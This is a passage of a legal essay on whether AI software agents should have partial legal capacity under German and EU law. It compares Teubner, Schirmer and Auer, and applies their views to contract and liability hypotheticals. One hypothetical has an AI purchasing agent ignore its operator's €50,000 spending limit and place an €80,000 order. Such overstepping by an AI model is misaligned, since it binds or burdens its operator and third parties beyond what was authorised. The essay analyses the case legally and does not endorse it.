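Gruber places software agents outside the category because they act too independently to be part of their user. Continually extending the user's duties to cover them would eventually demand more than a person can do. He prefers to compare the relation between user and agent to one between two people, and would give the agent partial legal capacity. At first this would cover only declarations of intent that the agent makes as a kind of representative. The agent could later be allowed to own property if creditors needed it. Gruber would not give agents basic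 rights, because he reserves these for beings whose minds and bodies are similar enough to ours for people to empathise with them.

The distinction improves on Teubner's scheme because it also covers systems that fail the autonomy test. The operator is responsible for such a system, as for an account or a tool. But the two categories overlap when an agent is closely tied to one person. An assistant that answers all of someone's email in her style may write unpredictable replies, yet her correspondents will treat them as hers.

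### Teubner and Schirmer compared

| | Schirmer | Teubner |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretical basis | Function, with existing German cases of partial legal capacity as models | Luhmann's systems theory and Latour's actants |
| Threshold | The agent takes in information, processes it and interacts with its surroundings | The agent chooses by optimising several criteria, and programmers can neither explain nor predict the result |
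| Number of statuses | One | Three, depending on the risk |
| What each grants | The capacities the agent's function requires, mainly those of a helper | Limited legal subjectivity for individual agents, joint attribution for associations, shared liability in risk pools |
| What each refuses | Personhood and any right the function does not require | Full legal personhood for software agents |

For a single agent with a single operator, the two proposals are nearly the same. Beckers and Teubner even adapt Schirmer's slogan, writing that legal form follows social function. The word "social" addresses a problem in Schirmer's account, which is whether the developer or the operator decides what an agent is for. On their view neither does, because the function depends on what people generally expect of an agent in that role. This works for robo-advisers, whose role is familiar, but not for new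 uses, where people have no settled expectations.

Schirmer and Teubner differ more on the threshold for legal capacity. Even a ticket machine meets Schirmer's criteria, so he relies on the word "autonomous" in his draft to exclude it. Teubner's test expressly excludes such machines, but it requires a court to investigate how the agent reached its decision.

In the K1 case, both Teubner and Schirmer would look to the agent's conduct and hold its operator responsible. They might reach different results in the Panama Papers case, depending on the facts. If one publisher employs the journalists and runs the software, Schirmer's rules make it liable for a mistake by either. His approach is harder to apply if several publishers cooperate, or if neither the journalist's work nor the software's would be wrongful on its own. Teubner's association covers both situations.

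The proposals differ most clearly in how they would handle the flash crash. Under Schirmer's draft § 90b, a court would have to find an agent that had acted wrongly before it could hold the operator liable. It might find one in Sarao's case, but not among the many firms whose algorithms merely reacted to falling prices. Recognising more legal subjects would not help. Beckers and Teubner ask how anyone could find the responsible one in a crowd of electronic persons. The risk pool makes all its members contribute, so nobody has to identify the responsible agent.

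Someone must decide who belongs to the pool, and Teubner says only that its limits should depend on what suits the collective management of the risk. For the flash crash, that could mean the high-frequency traders or everyone who used an algorithm that afternoon. More importantly for partial legal capacity, the pool is where Teubner's results differ most from Schirmer's, yet the agents in it need not hold any rights or duties. Germany already has a fund, financed by motor insurers, that compensates the victims of hit-and-run drivers without making cars legal subjects.

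### Auer's objections

Marietta Auer, a German legal theorist, replied to Teubner's post on the same blog the day it appeared. In *Rechtsfähige Softwareagenten*, Auer (2019) argued that even if software agents communicate, this does not settle whether they should hold rights. Otherwise ecosystems and communities of plants and animals would have to be legal subjects too, and she would sooner grant legal capacity to forests and ponds than to software agents. The law can also assign responsibility without creating a legal subject. Manufacturers are liable for defective products whatever their legal form, and this liability does not give them legal capacity.

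Teubner can answer the first part from his 2007 lecture, where he accepts that an actor in one part of society may have no standing in another. A software agent can become a legal subject because it communicates, and the law has a reason to make it one because decisions are delegated to it. The ecosystems would not be a problem for him either, since he says in the lecture that trees do have standing. However, trees gain it through associations with humans who speak for them, whereas a sales agent speaks for itself.

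Auer's point about manufacturers is harder for Teubner to answer. If the reason for a new status is that nobody would otherwise be responsible, any rule that makes someone responsible is enough. Teubner's reply is doctrinal rather than sociological. He holds that the German rules on representatives and on performance assistants (people a debtor uses to perform a contract) presuppose a helper with some legal capacity. If courts can apply those rules without that assumption, or reach the same results by other rules, his sociological argument does not show that they need a new legal subject.

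Auer's second objection is that unpredictability is a technical risk, like those in construction and road traffic, rather than autonomy. In private law, autonomy means the ability to shape one's own affairs responsibly, for instance by concluding binding contracts. Auer accuses Teubner of reducing this idea to unpredictable choice while using phrases such as "digital conscience" to give it the dignity of moral autonomy. The accusation about phrasing is unfair, because Teubner mentions a digital conscience only to say that the law must not require one. Auer also says that the decisions in his test cannot be corrected afterwards, whereas Teubner says that programmers can still correct them.

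The first two conditions of the test give Teubner a partial answer, since a bridge may collapse unpredictably but does not choose between alternatives. He could also drop the word "autonomy", because his argument needs only the claim that a human has delegated a decision and no longer controls it. But a dog also makes choices, often unpredictable ones, and German law makes its keeper liable without treating the dog as a legal subject. The third condition is weaker still, because it concerns what programmers know rather than what the agent does. If researchers found a way to explain a purchasing agent's choices, the agent would lose its legal status even though its operator had delegated just as much to it.

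Teubner and Auer disagree about whether the law must accept delegation to algorithms as a fact. Some German writers object on grounds of human dignity to any legal subjectivity for software. Teubner replies that anyone who considers delegating decisions to algorithms unconstitutional should demand a ban, rather than allow the practice and pretend that humans still decide. Auer sees nothing to ban, because in the legal sense only humans make autonomous decisions. Teubner assumes that social practice settles who decides, while Auer assumes that this is a question of legal classification, which practice cannot settle.

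Auer also rejects the idea of a threshold. She argues that it suggests cognitive and emotional abilities rise along a scale until they become legal responsibility, and that there is no such point. This objection misses Teubner's main claim, since he denies that inner abilities matter and expects each part of society to set its own threshold. He does speak of degrees of autonomy and of a threshold value, but the threshold can be a cut-off that lawyers choose for their own purposes. For example, German law lets people make contracts freely from the age of eighteen without assuming that their minds change on that day.

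On Teubner's view, whether an AI agent or its operator made a declaration depends on how many criteria the agent optimised and whether its programmers could explain the result. A supplier who receives an order from a purchasing agent cannot see either of these things. An age limit avoids this problem because anyone can check a date of birth. Mocanu's proposed registers could record which systems pass the test, but someone would have to examine each system first, and again whenever an update changed how it makes decisions.

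## What the status would change in contract and liability cases

### An order for €80,000

Suppose a manufacturer lets an AI purchasing agent spend up to €50,000 on parts. The agent predicts a shortage and orders parts for €80,000 from a supplier who doesn't know about the limit. The manufacturer, as the agent's operator, refuses to take them. By then the supplier has spent €3,000 preparing the delivery, from which it expected a €10,000 profit.

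On the prevailing view in Germany, the order is the operator's own declaration of intent (Willenserklärung), a statement meant to have legal effect. Liebig (2020), in *Künstliche Intelligenz im Rahmen von Art. 8 EGBGB*, explains that German law treats AI as a technical aid and attributes its output only to humans. The operator switched the agent on to place orders, so the operator must accept those orders as its own, even if nobody at the company knew of them. Courts read a declaration as a reasonable recipient would understand it (§§ 133, 157 BGB). The supplier saw an order for €80,000 and no limit, so there is a contract at that price.

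The operator could try to avoid the contract for mistake. § 119 BGB allows this if someone did not want to make a declaration with that content, and § 120 extends the rule to declarations that a messenger or a transmission device has transmitted incorrectly. In 2005 the Federal Court of Justice let an online retailer avoid the sale of a laptop for €245 because software had altered the price of €2,650 that an employee had entered. Here, by contrast, nobody at the manufacturer had decided on an order that the agent could have transmitted incorrectly. The agent misjudged demand, which looks more like a mistake in motive, and that generally does not justify avoidance. The operator can still argue that it never wanted to make any declaration above €50,000. If a court accepts this, the operator must avoid the contract without undue delay (§ 121) and compensate the supplier for relying on the order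 (§ 122), which means paying the €3,000 but not the lost profit.

Teubner calls the prevailing view an untenable fiction, since the human has delegated the decision. Konertz and Schönhof (2020), in *Das technische Phänomen „Künstliche Intelligenz“ im allgemeinen Zivilrecht*, also reject it, but they argue that an offer an agent generates by itself is often not a valid declaration at all. In their view, switching on a system is not normally a declaration, and no human acts when the offer goes out. Some writers compare the operator to a person who signs a blank form for someone else to complete. Konertz and Schönhof reply that a paper form warns the signer, whereas switching on an agent is like issuing an unlimited number of blank forms without noticing.

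Without a declaration there is no contract, and each side must return what it has received. The same would apply to a €40,000 order that the operator wanted, so a careful supplier would have to ask a human to confirm every order. Konertz and Schönhof make an exception for systems built for ordering and run by people with special knowledge of them, which may well cover a manufacturer's purchasing department.

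### The agent as representative

Schirmer and Teubner would treat the agent as a representative, who makes his or her own declaration in someone else's name (§ 164 BGB). Liebig points out that, besides legal capacity, a representative needs at least limited capacity to contract (§ 165 BGB), which German law gives to children from the age of seven. A statute would have to give the AI agent both.

An order within the €50,000 limit would then bind the operator, as it does on the prevailing view. The order for €80,000 exceeds the agent's authority, so under § 177 it binds the operator only if the operator approves it. If the operator refuses, the supplier can claim against the agent under § 179, choosing either performance or damages, including lost profit. A representative who did not know they lacked authority owes only reliance damages. Because the agent has no assets, Forster and Rieder see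 a liability gap. In this example, partial legal capacity moves the loss from the operator, who chose the agent and set its limit, to a supplier who could not have known of the limit.

Giving the agent money would not be enough to close the gap, because § 179(3) exempts representatives with limited capacity to contract from liability unless their legal representative consented to their actions. The exemption protects minors, and a legislature that used § 165 for AI agents would have to prevent it from covering them.

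Apparent authority would help some suppliers. If the operator had knowingly let the agent place larger orders before, or could have noticed and stopped them, a supplier who relied on this could hold the operator to the contract. The same is true if the operator had told the supplier that the agent buys on the operator's behalf and had not mentioned a limit. A supplier who receives a first order from an unknown agent could not invoke apparent authority, but could still recover its €3,000 by showing that the operator had supervised the agent carelessly.

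Compulsory insurance, or a fund to which manufacturers and operators contribute, could pay what the agent owes under § 179. Operators as a group would then bear the loss through their contributions. Forster and Rieder report the objections that the AI concerned may be impossible to locate, even with a register, and that a fund does not reliably protect the injured party against insolvency.

| Treatment of the €80,000 order | Is there a contract? | What the supplier can claim |
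|---|---|---|
| Operator's own declaration | Yes | The price, from the operator |
| Operator's own declaration, avoided for mistake | No | €3,000 from the operator |
| No valid declaration | No | Normally nothing, unless the operator was careless |
| Agent as representative, no apparent authority | No | €3,000 or €13,000 from an agent without assets |
| Agent as representative, with apparent authority | Yes | The price, from the operator |
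| Agent as representative, with insurance or a fund | No | €3,000 or €13,000, up to the limit of cover |

Auer objects that the rules on representation do not fit software. A representative traditionally has to be aware of making a declaration, and software has no such awareness. Teubner answers that the courts have replaced this psychological requirement with an objective test. In 1984, for example, the Federal Court of Justice held a savings bank to a letter that read like a guarantee, although the bank had not meant to give one. Conduct is enough if others may understand it as binding and the declarant could have realised this with proper care. Teubner thinks programmers can build knowledge of such norms into software.

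Auer considers this circular because Teubner infers the missing awareness from the need for the analogy. She also denies that any social norm treats a program's output as the program's own declaration. Konertz and Schönhof add the technical objection that humans would have to retrain the software whenever the norms changed. This objection is now much weaker, because current language models can usually identify whether a message would commit a buyer. Auer's point about social norms does not depend on the technology. Suppliers regard the company as the buyer under either theory, so commercial practice hardly shows whose declaration the order was.

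Auer's other objection concerns incentives. Under § 179, representatives who exceed their authority have to pay, which deters them from doing so. Auer cannot see how this would deter software. She asks why anyone would program an agent to weigh up liability with its own fictitious assets when they could program it not to exceed its authority. She is clearly right about spending limits, because the operator can have its payment system block any order above €50,000. An instruction such as "buy only from reliable suppliers" is harder to enforce this way. But § 179 also compensates the other party, even where the representative acted innocently and there was nothing to deter. The operator could pay that compensation just as well as the agent.

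### Breach of contract without fault by the operator

A different problem arises when an agent performs a contract badly. Suppose a warehouse company stores cheese for a wholesaler and lets an AI agent control the temperature. The agent chooses a setting that spoils cheese worth €30,000, even though the company had bought a reputable system, tested it and monitored it.

Under § 280 BGB, a debtor who breaches a contract must pay damages unless it proves that it was not responsible, which normally means that it was not at fault. The prevailing view treats the agent as a tool, so only the company's own fault counts. If the company proves that it took proper care, the wholesaler bears the €30,000. But if an employee had carelessly chosen the same setting, the company would have to pay however carefully it had selected and supervised the employee, because the employee would be a performance assistant,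 whose fault counts as the debtor's own under § 278.

Teubner bases his main argument on this difference. He holds that equal treatment requires a company to be liable whether it gives a task to a human or to software. Otherwise a company could reduce its liability by replacing staff with software, and the liability gap would widen as more companies did so. He would therefore make the agent a limited legal subject, so that § 278 can apply to it.

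Auer replies that damages are the exception in private law. A debtor is not generally liable for accidents, so the owner of the damaged goods bears the loss. She thinks most losses probably go uncompensated for this reason, and nobody finds that scandalous. This is a good answer to anyone who treats an uncompensated loss as proof of a defect in the law, but Teubner's argument rests on a comparison between two companies. Auer rejects the comparison as well, because a company can encourage care by claiming its money back from a careless employee, while software does not respond to such a threat. However, German writers usually justify § 278 by arguing that a debtor who benefits from using helpers should also bear the risk, and that reason applies to software too.

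A more serious problem for Teubner is that § 278 requires the assistant to be at fault. Konertz and Schönhof argue that an AI system cannot be at fault, because it is deterministic, could not have acted otherwise, and neither wants nor understands what it does. They conclude that legal capacity would change nothing. The argument from determinism is weak, since courts do not investigate whether an employee's brain is deterministic. They ask what a careful member of the trade would have done, and they could ask the same about a temperature setting. But German law also requires a person at fault to be capable of responsibility, and granting an AI system legal capacity does not make it so. Teubner relies on the trend towards objective standards to solve this problem.

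If courts are willing to use an objective standard, they may not need the new status. Konertz and Schönhof list several writers who would apply § 278 to technical equipment by analogy, including Wolf, who discussed the idea in 1989, but they reject the analogy themselves. Klingbeil instead proposed a statutory rule in the vacant § 279 BGB. The debtor would be liable for a machine whenever the debtor would have been liable for a human assistant in the same situation, whether or not the machine was at fault. Under this rule, the warehouse company would have to pay, and the agent would legally remain a thing.

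Konertz and Schönhof object that Klingbeil's rule introduces fictitious fault, and that neither his rule nor the analogy would cover unforeseeable conduct. German law attributes damage only to causes that were generally apt to produce it, which in their view excludes conduct that no observer could have predicted. This seems too strict, because anyone who lets software control a cold store knows that it may set a wrong temperature, even if nobody could have predicted the exact setting that night. Klingbeil's proposal therefore seems workable, and it provides the equal treatment Teubner asks for without making the agent a legal subject.

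### Harm to a stranger

If a company's delivery robot knocks down a pedestrian who has no contract with the company, she must generally show under § 823(1) BGB that the company intentionally or negligently injured her. If the company was careful, she has no claim against it under this provision.

Schirmer's draft § 90b BGB would apply the rules on auxiliary persons to AI agents, including § 831. Under that provision, anyone who uses another person for a task is liable for damage that person unlawfully causes while carrying it out. The helper need not have been at fault, so one obstacle to applying § 278 does not arise here. But employers can escape liability by proving that they selected and supervised the helper with proper care, and a company that bought a tested robot and monitored it could do this. Partial legal capacity would therefore shift the burden of proof to the company, which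 would help the pedestrian where nobody knows what went wrong. She would still bear the loss if the company proved that it had been careful, just as she would if a human courier had knocked her down. Konertz and Schönhof note that courts could apply § 831 by analogy without a new status, but doubt that the situations are similar enough.

Many writers favour strict liability, under which the operator pays even when not at fault. German law already makes the keeper of a motor vehicle strictly liable, including for self-driving cars, and animal keepers are often strictly liable too. Forster and Rieder point out that the courts refuse to extend such provisions by analogy, so strict liability for AI agents would require a new statute.

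Teubner rejects ordinary strict liability for autonomous agents because it covers a different risk. It makes someone who lawfully uses a dangerous thing pay if the danger materialises, whereas the risk with an autonomous agent, he argues, is that it makes a wrong decision. He would therefore make the operator liable for the agent's unlawful decisions, even if the operator did nothing wrong. If an AI agent that writes restaurant guides falsely reports that a restaurant failed a hygiene inspection, a court must weigh the restaurant's interests against the publisher's to decide whether the report was unlawful. Ordinary strict liability leaves no room for this, and strict liability statutes usually exclude purely financial losses such as lost bookings.

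Teubner's rule protects the restaurant better than ordinary strict liability would, but it may protect the pedestrian less. If the robot moved as carefully as any human courier could have and still knocked her down, its decision is hard to call unlawful. Konertz and Schönhof therefore think only liability without fault can close the gaps. They reject the objection that AI is too unpredictable for this, because nuclear accidents also cause unpredictable damage, and nuclear operators are strictly liable. But they doubt that all AI is dangerous enough to justify it, and give a self-learning chess computer as an example. Auer agrees with Teubner that special strict liability is not needed at present, but not with his reason. She thinks too little is known about how AI will cause damage, and expects courts to develop stricter duties of care and rules on the burden of proof.

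None of these rules requires the agent to be a legal subject. A statute could make the operator liable whenever the agent does something that would be unlawful if a human did it. Teubner supports the status because he thinks only an actor can make an unlawful decision, but Klingbeil's comparison with a human assistant would work here too.

Sometimes it is unclear whose system caused the harm, because the robot may have combined a map from one firm with software from another and instructions from a third. Linardatos (2021), in *Autonome und vernetzte Aktanten im Zivilrecht*, starts from the problem that the actions of autonomous and interconnected systems cannot be clearly assigned to one person. He examines whether an electronic person could serve to channel liability. The pedestrian would benefit from having a single defendant, provided that it had money. A legislature can also channel liability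 to an existing person, as nuclear law does by directing claims to the operator of the plant even if a supplier caused the accident.

Schirmer claims that partial legal capacity could provide a viable solution in contract formation "and even criminal law". The claim about criminal law is the hardest to support. German criminal law punishes only human beings, and companies face administrative fines instead. Someone who deliberately uses an AI agent to commit fraud is already guilty of fraud, as with any other tool. If nobody acted intentionally or negligently, making the agent a servant does not make anyone guilty. The status might make it easier to describe what the agent did, but to convict, a court would still have to find a human guilty.

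### Legislation since 2020

The European Union has dealt with liability without creating a new legal subject. In the 2020 resolution that rejected legal personality for AI, the European Parliament proposed two levels of liability for operators. Mocanu explains that operators of high-risk systems would have been strictly liable, while other operators would have been liable for fault, which the courts would presume. She finds it odd that the resolution stressed the operators' loss of control and yet relaxed the liability of many of them.

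The European Commission did not take up this scheme. Its 2022 proposal for an AI Liability Directive would have kept fault as the basis of liability but made claims easier to prove. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems, and in some cases could have presumed that a defendant's fault had caused the AI's output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year. The directive would not have helped the pedestrian against a careful company, since she would still have needed to establish fault.

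Member states must implement the new Product Liability Directive (Directive 2024/2853) by 9 December 2026, and it covers products placed on the market after that date. In December 2025, the German government approved a bill for a new Product Liability Act, which is to take effect on the same day as the implementation deadline. Older products remain subject to the 1989 Act.

The directive makes manufacturers liable for defective products without fault. It expressly covers software, whose inclusion Forster and Rieder still treated as an open question in 2021. Courts must now consider a product's ability to learn after its sale, and according to the recitals, a manufacturer who designs a product capable of unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm it causes. This counters Konertz and Schönhof's argument that unforeseeable behaviour by an AI system is not a defect. A court can presume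 a defect or its effect if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely. Manufacturers can still generally escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time.

The pedestrian gains most from the directive. If the robot was defective, she can claim against its manufacturer even if the delivery company was careful. She has no such claim if the robot was as safe as people are entitled to expect, and the directive does not make the company liable merely for operating it. The wholesaler cannot use the directive, because it protects only natural persons and excludes property used solely for professional purposes. The restaurant cannot use it either, because its loss is purely financial. The directive does not cover contract formation, so the general rules of the BGB still govern the dispute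 over the €80,000 order.
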